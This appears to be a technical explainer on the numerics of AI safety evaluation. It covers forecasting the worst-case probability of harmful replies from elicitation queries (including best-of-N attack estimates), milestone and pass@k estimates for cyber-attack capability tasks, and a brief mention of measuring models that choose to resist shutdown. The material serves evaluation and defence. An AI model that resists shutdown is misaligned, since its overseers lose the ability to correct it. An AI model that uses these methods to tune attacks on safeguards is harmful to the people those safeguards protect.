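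A program needs both log1p and expm1. If it uses log1p but finishes with `1 - exp(total)`, a total of −10⁻⁸ in single precision still gives zero.

The sum can go wrong too. Suppose a loop adds up a billion terms of −10⁻⁹ in single precision. When the total reaches −0.031, each further term is too small to change it, and the program reports a risk of 3 percent instead of 63. In Python, this line avoids all of these problems:

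`-math.expm1(math.fsum(math.log1p(-p) for p in probabilities))`

An estimated probability can also exceed 1, since importance weights have no upper limit. log1p then gets an input below −1 and returns NaN, according to cppreference. The evaluator should investigate such an estimate before capping it at 1.

### When only the logarithm of p is available

A program that stores ln p has to compute ln(1 − e^(−a)), where a = −ln p. Mächler compares two ways of doing this and finds that neither is accurate everywhere:

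- For a above ln 2, when p is less than a half, use log1p(−exp(−a)).
- For a up to ln 2, when p is a half or more, use log(−expm1(−a)).

The first version is the right one when harm is rare, and the second is needed when a harmful reply is almost certain. For example, if a is 10⁻²⁰, the first version returns minus infinity, while the correct answer is −46.05.

The same function gives the logarithm of the deployment risk. If A is −Σ ln(1 − p_i), the risk is 1 − e^(−A) and its logarithm is ln(1 − e^(−A)). When the risk is small, A is also small, so the second version applies. In Mächler's double-precision tests, the direct formula returned minus infinity for an input of 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. For 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, it returned a finite logarithm with a 1.8 percent error. Because the logarithm is near −37, that error is 0.68 nats, which makes the computed risk about twice the true value.

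If the event probabilities are so small that they underflow, A is computed as zero. But for p below about 10⁻¹⁶, ln(1 − p) equals −p to the full precision of a double. When the total risk is also tiny, its logarithm is therefore the log-sum-exp of the values of ln p_i, or ln n + ln p if they are all equal. For a billion queries at ln p = −800, the logarithm of the total risk is 20.7 − 800 = −779.3, so the risk is about 10⁻³³⁸.

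### When n times p is good enough

Multiplying n by p gives the average number of harmful replies. For rare events, this is close to the probability of at least one.

| n × p | Probability of at least one | Error from using n × p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.5% too high |
| 0.1 | 0.0952 | 5% too high |
| 1 | 0.632 | 58% too high |
| 10 | 0.99995 | not a possible probability |

The shortcut's relative error is about half of n × p while that product is small, so the shortcut is fine when n × p is below 0.01. The probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their probabilities. An evaluator can therefore use Σ p_i as an upper bound on the risk without assuming that the events are independent, as the exact formula does.

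### What independence assumes

Independence is a reasonable assumption if the event probabilities are known and the server samples each reply afresh. It fails if the server stores a reply and sends it to several people. It also fails when a user who gets a refusal rewords the question and tries again, because later queries then depend on earlier replies.

A less obvious problem arises when many attempts share one unknown probability. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) considers an attacker who makes N attempts at the same harmful question. Each question has its own success probability θ, and θ varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The attempts are independent only once θ is fixed. On average, the probability that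 all N attempts fail is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, this shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), far more slowly than (1 − p)^N does.

With α = 1, the formula becomes β / (β + N). If β is 999, the average success probability is one in a thousand, and after 10,000 attempts, 9 percent of the questions have still produced nothing harmful. Using the average as p in (1 − p)^N gives only 0.005 percent. The difference comes from questions with a very small θ, on which even 10,000 attempts usually fail. For other values of α, a program should use the log-gamma function, because Γ overflows for large arguments.

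The same reasoning applies to an evaluator's uncertainty about p. Suppose every query has the same p, which is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹³, and the model will answer ten billion queries. The risk of at least one unsafe output is nearly 1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so the overall risk is 0.50. Averaging the two values of p first would give 0.993. Averaging first is correct only when each query gets its own p independently, as when unrelated users send unrelated questions.

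Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also use a beta distribution to predict, from a small number of attempts, what happens over a very large number. They found that the standard ways of fitting such predictions have statistical flaws, which matter most when data are scarce, and that their own method was more accurate.

### Forecasting queries that nobody has tested

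The deployment risk formula requires an event probability for every query, but an evaluator may have measured only a thousand of the billion queries to come. The untested queries will probably include some with higher probabilities than any in the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast how much higher by using the highest probabilities in that set.

They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each one, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries that might draw out the answer, and discarded those that already contained a key word from it. They then measured each query's elicitation probability (its event probability) in three ways:

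- The probability of one fixed sentence that answers the question.
- The probability of a key word in that sentence, given the query and the part of the sentence before the word. This gives larger numbers, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply.
- The share of sampled replies that contain the key word.

Most of their experiments used the first two, which come from log probabilities and are much cheaper than sampling. They converted each probability p to a score:

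ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with the probability of a harmful reply. It is 0.37 for a probability of 0.5, −3.03 for 10⁻⁹ and −4.52 for 10⁻⁴⁰, so probabilities that differ by almost 40 orders of magnitude have scores that differ by less than 5.

The forecast assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls linearly as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives this some support. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, and one of them, the Gumbel, has a tail of this shape. Choosing the Gumbel is partly a guess, which Jones and colleagues motivate by analogy with the way a model's prediction error falls during training.

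The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the scores of the m evaluation queries. Treat the i-th highest as the score that a share S = i/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed.
2. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative.
3. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
4. Convert this score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

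Suppose that among 1,000 evaluation queries, the highest log probability is −66, the tenth highest is −104.6, and the other eight fall on a line between them when plotted as scores. The slope of that line is then −5. The forecast log probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is −26.3, a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹².

### One underflowed value in the fit

The score depends only on ln p, so a program that keeps log probabilities never has to compute p. If it does compute p in single precision, the tenth value in this example, e^(−104.6), underflows to zero. That value's score is then minus infinity, and the least-squares fit returns NaN.

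Attempts to patch the zero can do more damage than the NaN:

| Treatment of the tenth value | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Use ln p directly | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Replace the zero with 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.995 |
| Discard all zeros, then count the queries that remain | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Add 10⁻¹⁰ to every probability | None, because all ten scores are nearly identical |

Replacing the zero with 10⁻³⁰⁰ puts one point far from the other nine. This makes the slope much shallower, so the line rises to near certainty over 100,000 queries. Discarding the zeros is also wrong, because the other 990 queries have even lower probabilities and underflow too, so the program counts nine queries instead of 1,000.

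Rounding can also cause a problem when a harmful token's probability is close to one. If log-softmax rounds the token's log probability to zero, the score is plus infinity.

These numbers are realistic for this method. The charts by Jones and colleagues extend down to 10⁻⁴⁰ for the worst query in a deployment. Single precision stores 10⁻⁴⁰ as a subnormal number with about five significant digits, or as zero if flush to zero is enabled. The ten highest values in a smaller evaluation set would usually be even lower.

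The paper's charts of deployment risk extend down to 10⁻²⁰. In double precision, the formula 1 − ∏(1 − p_i) can't return anything between zero and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so any smaller values must come from another form of the calculation, such as the one with log1p and expm1. The paper and its appendices give the formula but not the number format or the code. Someone who repeats the experiment with the formula as printed could get zeros where the charts have points.

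### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment, the share of queries above a threshold such as 0.5, and the deployment risk. The errors below are average differences between base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

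| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Deployment risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Forecasts improved with more evaluation queries, and in one comparison, 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

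Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. The line through the top ten gave forecasts that were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the normal distribution.

The researchers forecast deployment risk by simulating a deployment. They drew a probability for each query, using the evaluation data for ordinary queries and the fitted line for rarer ones. They then combined these probabilities with the product formula. The deployment risk was sometimes high even though no single query had a high probability.

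A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled replies. The average logarithmic error was only 0.17, but the probabilities were much larger, which makes this error easier to keep small. Sampling also produced zeros. When fewer than ten queries had produced the key word after 100 replies each, the researchers drew 500 replies per query. They could not use the normal distribution because too many queries never produced the key word.

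They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the normal distribution.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. The line is fitted to ten points, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and that set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Their largest deployments had at most a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, so forecasts for billions of queries are untested. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. The forecasts also have no error bars.

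### Later tests

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful replies, rather than of one fixed sentence. They divided 7,725 reworded harmful questions at random into an evaluation set (30 percent) and a deployment set (the rest), used the first to predict the worst case in the second, and found the predictions reliable. This was a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set and different wordings of the same question could appear in both.

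Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model, with no clear trend as models got larger.

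Those figures come from only 44 evaluation prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, and from the least favourable deployment size for each model. In a separate analysis of one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum used larger evaluation sets and deployments ten times as large. On average, the forecast for offensive words was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. A fixed safety margin can't correct the method because the direction of its error varies.

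They separate the error into three main parts. The first is chance, which usually pushes the forecast up when the line uses ten points and may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second is curvature, since a line will miss if the true tail bends. The third arises when the deployment includes a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. If a share ε of all queries is of that kind, the probability of this happening is

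(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, an evaluation set of a million prompts has a 0.99 probability of containing none, while a deployment of ten billion contains about a hundred. Fitting a line to the evaluation scores cannot reveal them. The formula for the probability of at least one dangerous prompt among n, 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ, also fails in single precision, because 1 − 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1 and the result is zero.

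Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast accurate, but this can make the model more predictable by making it worse. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, one version of the training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks changes that would raise a prompt's risk score.

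The researchers compute log probabilities with a single-precision log-softmax and set no minimum value. In one experiment, training lowered the worst prompt's probability by about 83 powers of ten. A minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ would have hidden almost all of that drop. The training also ruined the model's ordinary replies, so they don't count the result as a success.

An evaluator could try to check the straight-line assumption by estimating the tail's shape from the data. The usual method fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the values above a high threshold. Its shape parameter is zero for the kind of tail that Jones and colleagues assume, positive for a heavier tail and negative for one with an upper limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates can give false positives. It proposes that evaluators commit in advance to a set of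 checks, including how well the curve fits and whether the estimated shape stays the same when the threshold changes.

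## Small success rates on dangerous-capability tasks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a harmful task from start to finish. The model works as an agent, which means that software prompts it repeatedly, runs the commands it writes and shows it the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps in 9 milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

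AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average but never finished. After ten failures in ten attempts, a model's success rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The average number of steps doesn't narrow this down much, because runs that all stop at one nearly impossible step can have the same average as runs that stop at many different steps.

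A success rate of zero can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other exercise, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that in May a newer version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Success rates also depend on the computing budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept rising with the amount of computation, with no observed plateau, so a success rate means little without the token limit.

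### Multiplying the success rates of the steps

AISI's posts give counts and averages, not a probability for a task that no run has finished. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to supply one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides the task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, runs it several times, and multiplies the success rates:

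P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_k | M_(k−1))

where M_i means that the agent has completed step i.

Suppose a task has two steps and the agent completes each 5 percent of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 400 runs. If the evaluator runs the whole task 100 times, there is a 78 percent chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead runs each step 100 times, the chance that at least one step has no successes is only about 1 percent, and the product of the two measured success rates estimates the rate for the whole task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that this product varies no more than the estimate from whole runs if the steps are necessary.

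Multiplying the success rates of a task's steps seldom causes numerical trouble. Ten steps at 1 percent each give 10⁻²⁰, which double precision stores to sixteen digits. The product would not round to zero until step 162. In single precision it rounds to zero at step 23, which would matter for a 32-step task, and in half precision at step 4.

### A step that the agent never completes

If the agent fails every run of one step, the observed success rate for that step is zero, and so is the product of the step rates, even if the agent always completes the other steps. Phuong and colleagues avoided this with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After c successes in n runs, the posterior mean success rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2).

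In the task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at each of the four steps. The uniform prior gives each step an average success rate of 1/12, and the product of the four rates is about 1 in 21,000. Another common prior, which adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, gives 1/22 for each step and a product of about 1 in 234,000. Both calculations use the same results, so the elevenfold gap comes entirely from the prior.

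An upper limit is more defensible. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites the one Phuong and colleagues reported for this task, a success probability below 1 in 2,700 for a single complete trial. It then uses the same forty failures to limit the probability that an agent completes the task if it keeps trying. This limit depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the data support a completion probability of at most 1 percent over 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that limit for only 10 attempts.

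Suppose a task has four steps, each with a known success rate of 1 percent, and an agent can make 100 attempts at individual steps. An agent that has to start over after each failure needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes among the 100 attempts, which has a probability of 1.8 percent.

### Steps that succeed together

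Suppose one in every hundred copies of a simulated network has a weak password that opens all ten machines, and the agent can break into a machine only in those copies. An evaluator who tests each step in a fresh copy finds a success rate of 1 percent per step and multiplies the ten rates to get 10⁻²⁰. The true success rate for the whole task is 1 percent, so the product is too low by a factor of 10¹⁸. The multiplication is correct, so changing the number format would not fix the error.

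Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a two-step version of this example to show why their own limits need a strong assumption, which the test doesn't check. The assumption is that, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of success at the next step never exceeds the rate the evaluator measured for that step.

The formula is correct, since P(M₂ | M₁) means the success rate among runs that completed the first step. Phuong and colleagues started later steps from a human-written solution, which can give a different rate. Højmark and colleagues instead continued from the agent's own successful runs. This would give the right answer in the password example, because only copies with the shared password would get past the first machine.

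### Testing the milestone method

Højmark and colleagues compared the estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now outdated. They ran each whole task and each of its steps 100 times. When they counted a run as successful only if it completed every step in the prescribed order, the method worked well, and only one task's actual rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval. When they judged runs only by the final answer, seven of the ten rates fell outside, and in all seven cases the estimate was too low.

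| Task | Steps | Correct final answers | Milestone estimate | Expert-assisted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a program | 2 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 5 | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone method doesn't count routes by which an agent could reach the right answer without submitting every intermediate result correctly. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, so the problem is probably worse for open-ended tasks such as debugging a large program.

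The relative error was largest for the rarest success, where the actual rate was 30 times the estimate. The actual rate is based on three successes, so the factor of 30 is rough. Most of the other tasks had success rates above 25 percent, and the experiment can't show how large the method's error would be for a one-in-a-million event.

### Help from an expert, counted in bits

For steps that the agent couldn't complete, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert choose the agent's actions. Each time the agent has to act, the model generates several possible continuations, and the program sorts them by completion probability. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the expert's help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). The estimated success rate is the product of these probabilities over all the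 choices.

The first continuation counts as one bit, which multiplies the estimate by 1/2, and the third counts as 3.6 bits, a factor of 1/12. The factor is never more than 1/2, even at a step where every continuation would have worked. An agent that needs 20 actions therefore gets an estimate of at most one in a million, even if it always succeeds. For the doubling task in the table, eight first choices in a row give the reported estimate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4 percent, but the model completed the task 96 percent of the time.

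Højmark and colleagues describe this as importance sampling with the wrong weights. They found that the estimates were too low for all ten tasks and bore little relation to the actual success rates.

Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the average because a failed run has probability zero, which is an infinite number of bits. If two of a task's three runs failed, leaving them out would triple the estimate.

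### Scoring a reference solution

When the other methods failed on a task, Phuong and colleagues took a solution written by a person and calculated, token by token, the probability that the model would write the same actions.

Multiplying the token probabilities of a specific long solution causes underflow, which the program can avoid by adding their logarithms instead. For a solution of 2,000 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the product is about 10⁻⁶⁰². Even when computed correctly, this value is a very poor guide to the success rate, because a model could give this exact text that probability and still solve the task every time with different solutions.

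The result is only a lower bound on the success rate. Strictly, this holds only if the agent's tools respond predictably, because the calculation leaves out the probability of their responses.

### Several attempts at the same task

Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of hacking tasks, reports pass@3 and limits each attempt to 150 or 500 actions, depending on the type of task.

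Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the usual way of estimating pass@k, along with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The share of choices that contain at least one success is therefore

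pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, any group of k attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction of all such groups that contain only failures has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased. Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k instead underestimates pass@k on average. With one success in 200 attempts, this gives 0.39 for pass@100, while the unbiased formula gives 0.5. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms the bias in simulations and also applies the unbiased formula to repeated attempts to get past a model's safety training.

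Chen and colleagues warn that direct calculation produces "very large numbers and numerical instability". They used 200 attempts and values of k up to 100. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10⁵⁸, which is too large for single precision. Double precision can hold it but not 200 factorial, so a program that computes the binomial from factorials still fails. With 1,030 attempts and k = 515, the binomial itself exceeds the largest double. If both binomials overflow, the program divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN.

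Most of the factors cancel. Written out in factorials, the ratio is

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = [(n − k)! / (n − c − k)!] / [n! / (n − c)!]

Each bracket is a product of c consecutive whole numbers, and pairing them up gives

pass@k = 1 − ∏ (1 − k/i), for i from n − c + 1 to n

*Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022) prints this form, and the HumanEval code also evaluates the product term by term. No factor exceeds 1, so nothing overflows. If there are fewer than k failures, every group of k samples contains a success, so the program should return 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that adds logarithms, which needs the same exception to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Subtracting from 1 is safe here because the smallest nonzero estimate is k/n, which occurs when there is a single success.

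When c is zero, the product has no factors and equals 1, so the estimate is zero for every k. After 200 attempts with no successes, the estimate of pass@100 is 0, although the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true value is about 0.78.

Kazdan and colleagues point out that the formula is also undefined when k is larger than n. They fit a beta distribution to all the tasks together, which still gives a forecast in that case. The fit can include tasks with no successes because the model always gives that outcome a positive probability. They also give a larger share of the attempts to the hardest tasks, since learning whether an easy task has a success rate of 25 or 75 percent hardly affects a forecast for large k. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions, which can fit a group of nearly impossible tasks alongside easier ones. With either method, the forecast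 for an unsolved task depends heavily on the other tasks and on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### Averaging the logarithms of success rates

Developers also try to forecast what a larger model will be able to do. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It fitted the curve

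−(mean of ln pass rate) = a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of training computation and a and b are positive constants. One problem with an observed pass rate of zero makes the mean minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once. It also left the 15 hardest problems out of the six difficulty groups for which it registered predictions. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

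A small example shows the effect of leaving problems out. An evaluator gives two models five tasks, with 100 attempts at each. The second model was trained with ten times as much computation as the first.

| Task | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 |

The evaluator wants to forecast the pass rate of a third model with ten times the computation of the second. On OpenAI's curve, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the mean logarithm by the same factor, so two models are enough to make the forecast. The last column converts the mean logarithm back into a typical pass rate, the geometric mean.

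| Treatment of the zero | Mean ln, first model | Mean ln, second model | Forecast for the third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | −∞ | −2.29 | none |
| Drop task 5 for the first model only | −2.13 | −2.29 | 0.09 |
| Drop task 5 for both models | −2.13 | −1.71 | 0.25 (four tasks) |
| Replace it with 0.005 | −2.76 | −2.29 | 0.15 |
| Replace it with 10⁻¹⁰ | −6.31 | −2.29 | 0.44 |

Dropping task 5 only for the first model makes the second model look worse, although it did better on every task, because its one success on task 5 adds a very low pass rate to its average. Dropping the task for both models, as OpenAI's rule would, gives a consistent comparison but no forecast for task 5, which may be the dangerous one.

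With a replacement value, the forecast depends on a number that the evaluator made up. The value 0.005 represents half a success in 100 attempts, so it is at least related to the size of the test. With 10⁻¹⁰, the first model's score is so low that the second model seems to have improved enormously, and the curve predicts further large gains. The ordinary average of the pass rates needs no replacement value and rises from 0.164 to 0.220, but task 5 contributes only 0.002 of that increase.
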